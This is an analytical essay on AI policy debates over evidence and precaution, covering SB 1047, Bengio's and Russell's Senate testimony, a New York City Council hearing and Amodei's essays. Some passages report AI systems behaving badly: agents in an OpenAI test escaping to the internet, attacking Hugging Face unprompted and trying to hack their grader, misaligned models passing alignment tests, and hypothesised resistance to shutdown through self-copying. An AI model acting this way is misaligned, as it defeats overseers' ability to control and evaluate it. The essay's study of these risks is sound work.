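Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a careful version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They write that researchers have a very limited understanding of how advanced models work and how they may affect society. Researchers also disagree about which risks to put first, when those risks will arrive and who should deal with them. The paper argues that a major law may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risk they are addressing, so "highly committal" policy should require evidence of risk that meets a high standard.

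The argument for waiting also depends on the evidence arriving before the harm does. Bommasani and colleagues think that current models may not be able to cause devastating harm, but expect much more powerful and riskier ones soon. They therefore want an early warning system, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. The case for waiting would fail if the warnings came too late or when nobody could act on them.

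This is a better position than refusing to act until everyone is sure. It requires more evidence for larger commitments, as it should if the harm from a false alarm matters. A false alarm that leads to a national licensing system does far more harm than one that leads to some extra forms. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency now, possibly including a registry of capable models, though they want further study of which developers and models such rules should cover.

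The paper's most useful proposal is a blueprint that pairs conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. It would work like an if-then commitment for governments, so people with different forecasts could agree on it. But the paper leaves the conditions for later work, and it doesn't define "highly committal" or say what a high standard of evidence would be. Until someone specifies the conditions, a legislator who wants to wait can always say that the evidence is not yet good enough.

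The same seventeen people and three others returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025, no longer assuming that evidence would emerge on its own. In Stanford HAI's interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not stop governments from acting. Lawmakers could give companies reasons to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results, and could protect people who test models in good faith. He also acknowledged that others had used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation.

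Martin Casado, who invests in AI companies at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), would accept new rules that depart from existing law only once people understand AI's marginal risk. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) points out that existing law already covers every computer system, including those that use AI. In his view, discussion of AI's marginal risk still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals, and rules without a clear target waste effort that could have gone into real security. His example is attempts to put back doors into encrypted phones, which he thinks might even have made people less safe.

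Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues, who would compare AI with existing technology such as search engines. He means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that made an old kind of attack ten times as common might not meet that definition. It also makes his conclusion almost automatically true, because nobody could identify a marginal risk without already having decided that policy must change.

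Casado's evidence is that earlier fears mostly did not come true. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effect on security threats. Deepfakes had not visibly swung the 2024 US election either, and he concluded that AI appeared to be "tremendously safe". These are fair points against people who made those particular predictions. They are much weaker evidence about later models with new abilities, and Casado was writing before the cybersecurity findings that Amodei cites as his reason for now wanting binding rules. His firm, a16z, has still kept its position. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* repeats that any new AI laws should be evidence-based and clearly define marginal risks.

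### Resilience as protection in the meantime

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest account of how to protect the public while the evidence comes in. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet. If they are right, drastic measures designed for a hard-to-control superintelligence would make things much worse.

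The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. An intervention is extraordinary, in the paper's sense, to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. SB 1047 arguably had the first two features but not the third, because it had passed both houses of a legislature.

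Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that the best models anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones. A government could delay the spread of advanced models by a few months by restricting releases, but a longer delay would require it to control more and more of what people build and publish.

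Some opponents of legislating now would rather strengthen defences where attacks do their damage. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding flaws in their software. These measures are worth having whether or not an attacker uses AI, so people can support them without agreeing about how dangerous the next model will be.

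The best precedent is in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these tools, and software became safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either.

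Their argument has some gaps. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders a few months, which may be the time a hospital needs to repair its systems. If so, restrictions and resilience look less like alternatives. Their examples also concern misuse by people, who must buy materials or break into a system. It is less clear what would make a society resilient to an AI system that its developers could not control.

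The larger difficulty is that governments have not built the resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US record "underwhelming" and say there has been no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. They think officials are drawn to restrictions partly because the president can impose them alone, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among agencies. If they are right, the case for waiting is weaker, because a government that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience and then doesn't fund resilience leaves the public without either.

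Resilience also suits AI companies because, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, it doesn't impose costs on them. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. That money may be very well spent, but this form of safety spending also leaves OpenAI free to release its models.

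By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had written *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. They describe resilience as the most neglected part of a broad set of defences that also includes alignment. They are founding a nonprofit, STABL, partly to measure whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. These tests partly provide the early warning that the 2024 paper called for, but the three have not said which result would make them support restrictions.

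### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill. It would have required a developer that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing, according to *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to give their safety plans to California's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

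Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress opposed California's AI bill (Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024)). OpenAI and Meta also opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). Not all of these opponents' reasons concerned a lack of evidence.

If a study had proved that summer that a new model could help someone kill thousands of people, only some of the objections would have disappeared.

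### Objections that depended on missing evidence

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the clearest objection of this kind. In a letter to Wiener published by the committee's Democrats, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons. She also thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and fake intimate images. A study showing that advanced models could cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons would have completely answered her first objection. Her second would still have been a reason to pass other laws as well, but a much weaker reason to oppose this bill.

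Lofgren's other scientific objection was that developers did not yet have standardised tests to confirm that a system might cause a "critical harm", but the bill tied liability to guidance that assumed such tests. This objection is stronger, since it is unfair to penalise a company for failing a standard that nobody has written. However, it was a reason to delay or rewrite only the liability provisions, because a developer can write and publish its safety procedures before the science of testing is mature, as several had already done voluntarily.

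Newsom also appealed to evidence in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), though he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He said that developers must adopt safety protocols, but he would not accept a solution that lacked what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Mowshowitz found Newsom's call for protocols hard to reconcile with the veto, because requiring them was the bill's main provision.

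Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it used the wrong measure of danger. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only large and expensive models, when a smaller one might be just as dangerous. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) also quotes his complaint that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. A model's cost is a crude guide to its risk, but the possibility that small models are dangerous is a reason to cover more models, and only the complaint about basic functions is a reason to cover fewer.

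When he called for more analysis, Newsom said that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had criticised the bill, and with other researchers. A working group that included Li published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June, and California later passed the narrower law that requires developers to publish frameworks. A call for more evidence can therefore end in legislation, though in this case it took about a year and the legislation was weaker.

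### Objections that evidence would not have answered

Some opponents objected to a state regulating AI. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that they belonged at the federal level. These are separate claims, because proof of the danger would have made federal action more urgent but would not have shown that a state should step in unless Congress was likely to do nothing. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wanted safeguards, sent within days of the veto. It asked members of Congress who had requested the veto to lead on the parts of the bill they had said they supported. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a comparable law.

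Two trade associations for software and consumer technology companies, the SIIA and the CTA, warned that the bill would lead innovators to consider leaving California and expose those that stayed to "perpetually uncertain liability" (SIIA and CTA, 2024). In a separate letter quoted by Government Technology, members of Congress said that the bill created unnecessary risks for the state's economy with "very little public safety benefit". The cost to business doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, but calling the economic risks unnecessary is partly a judgment about that danger, because by the break-even rule a large danger can justify a large cost.

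A third group of critics thought the bill regulated the wrong people. A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. This objection rests on a principle about responsibility, and Kapoor and Narayanan hold a similar one. Evidence could still weaken the case for this principle, because punishing the culprit is a poor remedy for an attack that kills thousands, and there may be no culprit to punish if a model escapes human control.

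Makers of open models can't supervise what strangers do with copies of the weights they publish, so they feared any law that might hold them responsible for it. The bill dealt with part of this problem by tying liability and the shutdown duty to models that a developer directly controls. People still disagreed about whether publishing powerful models does more good than harm, and evidence about the models' abilities would have helped resolve only part of that disagreement.

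Opposition to SB 1047 depended less on the lack of evidence than the language of the debate suggested. Someone who thought that Congress should act, or that developers should not be held responsible for what their users do, could say the bill was not evidence-based, but new evidence would not have to change either view. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted a sudden increase in calls for evidence-based policy at the time and observed that many of the people making them doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Their doubt doesn't make their arguments wrong, but legislators should ask each of them which finding would change their mind about the bill.

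### The tobacco and climate precedents

Critics of the evidence-first argument compare it to earlier arguments for delaying action on other dangers. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced similar tactics through disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. In each, people with an interest in delay promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and told the public it was too early to act.

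*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares opposition to AI legislation with earlier opposition to action on tobacco and climate change. It asks readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from the 2024 letter in which Lofgren and her colleagues opposed SB 1047.

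The resemblance is striking but proves little about motive, because anyone who honestly found the evidence thin would use much the same words. The quiz also draws on disputes in which the warnings turned out to be right. Kapoor and Narayanan cite examples on the other side. The US government restricted the export of encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later officials rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Judging how suspicious to be when an industry asks for more evidence would require counting both kinds of case, not just a few famous ones chosen by either side.

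Tobacco also differs from AI in an important way. Cigarettes had already killed large numbers of people, and the companies were concealing what they knew. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, notes that S. J. Green was head of research at British American Tobacco while the company was hiding evidence. He later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". AI companies can't hide a record of catastrophes that have not happened. Hiscott herself points out another difference, which is that some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their products. (On a cynical reading, she adds, this encourages regulators to depend on those same leaders for advice.)

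The early debates about the ozone layer and global warming are closer to the AI case. Oreskes and Conway describe scientists who predicted damage before anyone had detected it and wanted to prevent it, but could not prove it was coming. But those scientists worked from chemistry and physics that others could check, whereas people who worry about AI disagree about the basic mechanism of harm. Both precedents support a modest warning that an industry that gains from delay should not judge when there is enough evidence, but they give no reason to believe that AI companies secretly know a disaster is coming.

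### Whether waiting prevents the evidence from arriving

Casper and colleagues have a better argument than the historical one. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about openly offensive answers than about subtle bias. And the evidence can't include kinds of accident that haven't happened yet; the space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

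Lawsuits make this worse because a company can lose a case over an engineer's old email about a possible defect. Legal guides therefore warn businesses to be careful about what their staff put in writing. A developer that investigates a danger and records it may be worse off in court than one that never looked. This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A legislature that waits for evidence before requiring companies to document risks leaves them with a reason not to produce that evidence.

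Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a rule on nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list fifteen evidence-seeking policies, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they wrote, in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government institute for studying AI risks.

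Casper and colleagues therefore disagree with Bommasani and colleagues less than the tone of the paper implies. Both groups want a higher standard of evidence for more burdensome rules, and both want disclosure soon. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the 2024 proposals were too vague to hold anyone to. For example, the first milestone was a classification of AI risks, but they point out that a large public database of such risks already existed. Without a way to tell whether a milestone has been met, nobody can know when to stop waiting. The 2025 version addresses much of this objection by including testing before release and legal protection for testers.

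SB 1047 contained both kinds of regulation they distinguish. The duty to write, publish and follow a safety protocol was mostly process regulation, and on their reasoning the lack of evidence was a reason to support it. The attorney general's power to hold developers liable was a heavier burden, and Lofgren's complaint about missing tests had some force against it. They also defend cost thresholds like the one in the bill. They admit that cost is a poor proxy for danger, but argue that applying a process rule to a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible".

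That conclusion seems premature. Independent assessors need access, skill and time. Another item on the list would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which could be expensive for whichever company compares poorly. Companies would also write most of the documents themselves, and they might produce long reports that reveal little, which is the pointless compliance work that Amodei had feared. Casper and colleagues rely on outside scrutiny to prevent this, so their approach depends largely on whether outsiders have the access to check what the companies write.

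Opponents also fear that reporting rules will lead to much stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the reported information persuaded lawmakers to adopt them, and that a democratic society doesn't need protection from its own access to information. People who have asked for evidence-based policy will find this hard to dispute.

### The charge of undisclosed industry ties

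Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 paper because, by their count, five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect but listed only their academic posts. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies, among them Li's World Labs and the data company Databricks. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it doesn't name them.

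The complaint about disclosure is fair. A legislator who reads that seventeen academics want strong evidence before strict rules would like to know that some of them own part of the industry. But calling the ties "conveniently hidden" is an exaggeration, since the founder of a well-known company can hardly keep that role secret. The ties also don't show that the argument is bad. The other twelve academics signed the same text, which proposes transparency requirements that some of those companies might have had to meet.

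According to Fortune (2024), Casado said at a conference in December 2024 that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and added, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation". He said he had in fact been driving it on SB 1047. His candour lets readers discount what he says, but it doesn't help with the harder problem that the people who best understand frontier models often have money or careers that depend on those models.

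### Who cites evidence to federal regulators

If companies want policy to follow the evidence, one might expect them to supply plenty of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this using public comments to federal agencies. An agency that plans a rule or wants advice opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments from 40 dockets on AI, after removing very short submissions and copies of form letters. They used language models to extract the citations and compared commenters while controlling for comment length.

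Businesses cited sources less often than every other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited them less. Trade associations and coalitions cited sources 1.67 times as often as businesses, government bodies 2.15 times, civil society groups 2.32 times and universities 2.40 times. In a comment of typical length, a business would cite about four sources and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

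Tran and colleagues say that this conflicts deeply with the industry's calls for evidence-based policymaking, which they suggest are a "potential delay tactic". Their data can't show that, because they counted citations without examining why anyone cited a source or whether a comment asked for a rule or opposed one. They also grouped businesses that wanted stricter regulation with those that wanted none, and did not measure how long any rule took. They describe an earlier study of tobacco regulation that did separate the two sides. It found that opponents of the rules relied more on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that had not been peer reviewed.

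The gap also has innocent explanations. A company may describe its own product from direct knowledge and have nothing to cite. It may also leave the references to its trade association, and these associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not supply more technical material than others, which counts against the common suspicion that industry wins by overwhelming regulators with it. But when a company asks an agency to wait for better evidence, the results give the agency a reason to ask what evidence the company already has.

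## Demanding obligations because safety cannot be shown

People who want strict obligations now cite the same lack of evidence as people who want to wait. They argue that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible and that nobody can show it won't happen, so developers should have to prove their systems safe before going ahead. Two computer scientists made this precautionary argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

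### The argument in 2023

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award for helping to develop the methods behind current AI, explains in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) why harm from AI might be permanent. Developers can't spell out everything they want from an AI system, and they tend to fix the gaps only after a system has exploited them. If the system is more capable than people, each gap could cause "major or irreparable harm", and humanity may get only a few chances. A system that must keep running to achieve its goal might also resist being switched off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers.

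This argument explains how the harm could happen, rather than only claiming that something terrible could. Its last step is the most open to doubt, because people can usually repair the damage from faulty software, and permanent damage requires a system that nobody had built as of 2023.

The second premise is that nobody can show the harm won't happen. Bengio told the senators that no advanced system had been shown to be safe from loss of control. He imagined a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and asked whether it would be *impossible* for it to copy itself, make money by fraud or pay people to help it. He concluded that strong guarantees are hard to give. That is true, but nobody can guarantee what a machine that doesn't exist will be unable to do, so guarantees would be just as hard to give if the danger were tiny.

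Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had firmer grounds for the premise. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) points out that researchers can't tell what goals a language model has picked up in training because they don't understand how it works inside. His group had also studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. A system can therefore do very well in every ordinary test and still fail badly in a situation its developers didn't anticipate.

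Both men concluded that the burden of proof belongs on developers. Russell said the same rule already applied to aircraft, medicines, nuclear power and even sandwiches. The provider has to show that the product meets safety criteria, he said, and "If that's not possible, so be it." Bengio quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had written that a plane would not be allowed to take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely.

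The conclusion also depends on how much a delay would cost. Bengio acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks" but leaned towards prudence because the harm could be so large. Russell thought it far better to prepare too early than too late. He also put the possible value of general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 5%, a one-year delay would cost almost 5% of that value, or roughly $670 trillion. Counting only money, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing the whole benefit by about five percentage points. If the lives lost in an extinction also count, a smaller reduction would be enough, perhaps a much smaller one.

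Russell himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison with aircraft. Regulators know what tests a safe plane should pass, but he said nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threaten human existence. Developers couldn't have met a standard that nobody knew how to write, so a strict version of his rule would have banned every system it covered. His remark "So be it" suggests he accepted this.

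Russell proposed some basic interim requirements whose violation people could observe. A provider would have to withdraw a system from the market immediately if, for example, it copied itself or broke into other computers. He said a system could meet all of these requirements and still be dangerous.

### What the witnesses in New York did not know

The argument had reached people drafting rules by October 2026, when all 51 members of the New York City Council sat as one committee to consider ten AI bills. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over more than ten hours.

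Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, thought a loss of control was more likely than not and told the council it could end in human extinction. Some of his reasons came from what he had seen at work. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore", and he described his last job at Anthropic as an effort to automate himself (Gioino reports both remarks). These are useful observations about how carefully the companies work, but they don't show that the probability of losing control is above 50%, which is his judgement.

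The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered "I don't know" and said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to Izaguirre. Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation, said he didn't have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* quotes Menin calling the inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best". Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena.

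Dwyer had a point. By the break-even rule, if a 1% chance of catastrophe already justifies a precaution, a true figure of 20% wouldn't change that decision. But the figure affects how much a company should give up. Someone who put the risk at 1% might settle for better safeguards, but at 20% they might stop building frontier models altogether. And if OpenAI doesn't know that the risk is below 1%, it may already be taking a risk that it calls unacceptable.

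Dwyer also said that developers should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. Here an AI company is itself making the precautionary argument, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Two months earlier, OpenAI had continued to develop its Astra model under tighter security even though it could not rule out that the model had the highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI may well believe it has an extremely strong case that it can control Astra, and the council would learn more from reading that case than from hearing a percentage.

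Menin's question favoured witnesses who were willing to guess. Coxon and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave estimates and the company staff did not, but nobody in the room had measured the danger. Her point was stronger if she meant that a company can't reassure the public about a risk when it has no idea how large that risk is.

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, testified that developers are already bad at noticing when an AI system has the wrong goals and will soon be worse, so they may think they have solved the problem when they have only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". He also rejected the argument that China would go ahead anyway, saying the United States should not let its own companies risk people's lives even if China might later do the same. In that case, American restraint would have delayed the danger rather than prevented it, and its value would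 depend on what people did with the extra time.

Jumaane Williams, New York's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest, and why. NYC Public Advocate (2026) argues that lawmakers should aim for that guardrail. The question is a clever way to find out what companies want to protect, but a company might resist a rule because it is expensive and useless, so its reasons matter more than which guardrail it names.

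### Amodei's step from an incident to a forecast

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei begins his case for slowing down with two recent developments. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident at OpenAI, in which agents in an internal test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

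Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

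This forecast depends on several claims with very different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes attack systems without being asked | Observed at OpenAI, with less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic |
| Agents will be far more capable within a year | A recent trend, which may or may not continue |
| They will be about as misaligned as these were | Assumed |
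| A swarm will get away from its developer | Partly observed, since these agents reached the internet and OpenAI took days to find out |
| Defenders will fail to stop it | Assumed |
| The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | A rough figure, qualified by "potentially" |

The incident is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the fourth. It is especially strong evidence because Russell had listed breaking into other computers as unacceptable behaviour three years earlier, so critics cannot be accused of choosing the warning sign afterwards. His remedy, withdrawal from the market, would do little about an internal test. But a small accident is much better evidence of how often things go wrong than of how bad they can get.

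Amodei says only that a swarm *could* be capable of this, and the claim can justify precautions even if it probably won't come true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that the capabilities arrive, a 50% chance that the misalignment persists, a 30% chance that a swarm escapes and a 20% chance that the defences fail, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all four is 2.1%. If the damage would be $300 billion, the expected loss is $6.3 billion, and a precaution that halved the risk would be worth about $3 billion. Someone who thinks the forecast describes what will happen next year will want to spend far more.

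Amodei reasoned similarly at the 2023 hearing, where he testified alongside Bengio and Russell. He said that AI tools could fill in some of the hard steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He called these "the first nascent signs of danger" and extrapolated to a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. About two and a half years later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it could no longer rule the danger out. So he was right that the risk would grow, but it is still unclear whether it grew as fast as he forecast. His forecast is also very hard to prove wrong, because it predicted only a "substantial risk".

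In the September essay, Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can go wrong in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Most calls for a pause give a weaker account of what the time is for.

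Amodei's November essay is less cautious about what he doesn't know. He argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to improve the industry's standards. The objection seems right about the burden of proof. Amodei makes a strong case that careless development is dangerous, but that doesn't show that careful development is safe. If developers must demonstrate safety, he needs evidence that the right choices can make the risks very small.

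### Does the alarm serve the people who raise it?

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Critics who allege hype say a company advertises its product by calling it dangerous, because a technology that might take over the internet must be powerful. Anthropic was telling potential investors about a $30 trillion market at about the time it was warning the public.

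Karpf thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his sincere concern, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He describes Amodei's proposals as measures that all benefit Anthropic. If the government requires every developer to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, Anthropic's rivals bear most of the new cost.

Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Karpf asks who would pay them. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for those jobs, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose books it audited before both collapsed. Bank supervisors can work inside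 banks, he says, because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

This is a serious objection to a voluntary scheme. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asks governments in the same essay to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators. In November he included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation.

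Strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If evaluations and audits cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 40% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, as several bills do, but the burden on open models is harder to avoid. Russell wanted providers to be able to shut down a system and every copy of it, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights. Bengio wanted to restrict access to the most capable models to licensed people and organisations.

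Either rule would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley called a world in which two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare". Bengio had anticipated this worry and proposed that many of the licensed organisations be required to spread the benefits. That would share the gains from AI, but only licence holders would still be able to build it.

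Self-interest can't be the whole explanation for this argument if people with opposite financial interests make it. Bengio and Russell were university professors with no model to sell, and Coxon left a leading company to give his warning. Turner's departure is weaker evidence on this point, because he left over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Former employees may still own shares, but campaigning for strict regulation is unlikely to raise their value.

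Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company seeking regulatory capture would oppose both positions, because it would want a single national standard and immunity for following it. However, the liability Amodei defends depends on fault, so it would cost least for a company with a good safety record, which is how Anthropic sees itself.

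The charges of hype and capture also support different policies. Legislators can ignore the warnings if they are only advertising, but if they are sincere and also convenient for the companies, legislators should take the danger seriously and have someone other than the companies write the rules. Karpf holds the second view and wants regulation that companies don't design, so his criticism of Amodei doesn't support the case for having no regulation.

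### What evidence would be enough?

People who demand proof of safety should be able to name a finding that would change their minds, and so should opponents of legislation. Russell comes closest to naming one. He hoped for AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety, which hardware would check before running them. But such a proof needs a precise definition of "safe", and he had told the senators that nobody could yet write one for the worst risks. Bengio would ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe" and wanted independent audits, but in the same testimony he asked how anyone could design tests to verify alignment. Coxon accepts that the risk depends on what developers do, so legislators should ask him which safeguards would lower his estimate, and by how much.

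Kokotajlo counts a failed test as a sign of danger and a passed test as almost no evidence of safety. This is more reasonable than it sounds, though it can make his position look impossible to satisfy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. Aligned models pass a certain test 95% of the time, and misaligned ones, which can often recognise a test, pass 90% of the time. The chance that the model is misaligned rises to 67% if it fails, but falls only to 49% if it passes. Kokotajlo told the council that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which is some evidence that misaligned systems do pass.

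By the same arithmetic, a test that misaligned models passed only 5% of the time should reassure Kokotajlo, because a pass would cut the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 5%. Researchers could estimate that rate by deliberately training misaligned models and checking how many pass. He could fairly object that a model that became misaligned by accident might hide it better. But if he rejected every such experiment for that reason, no result could count in a developer's favour, and he would be asking for a permanent ban.

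Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't say there what would persuade it. He too should answer that question, because until he does, the company can keep building as long as it remains optimistic.

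## How governments turn uncertain evidence into duties or delay

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. (The published list includes China but not the United States.)

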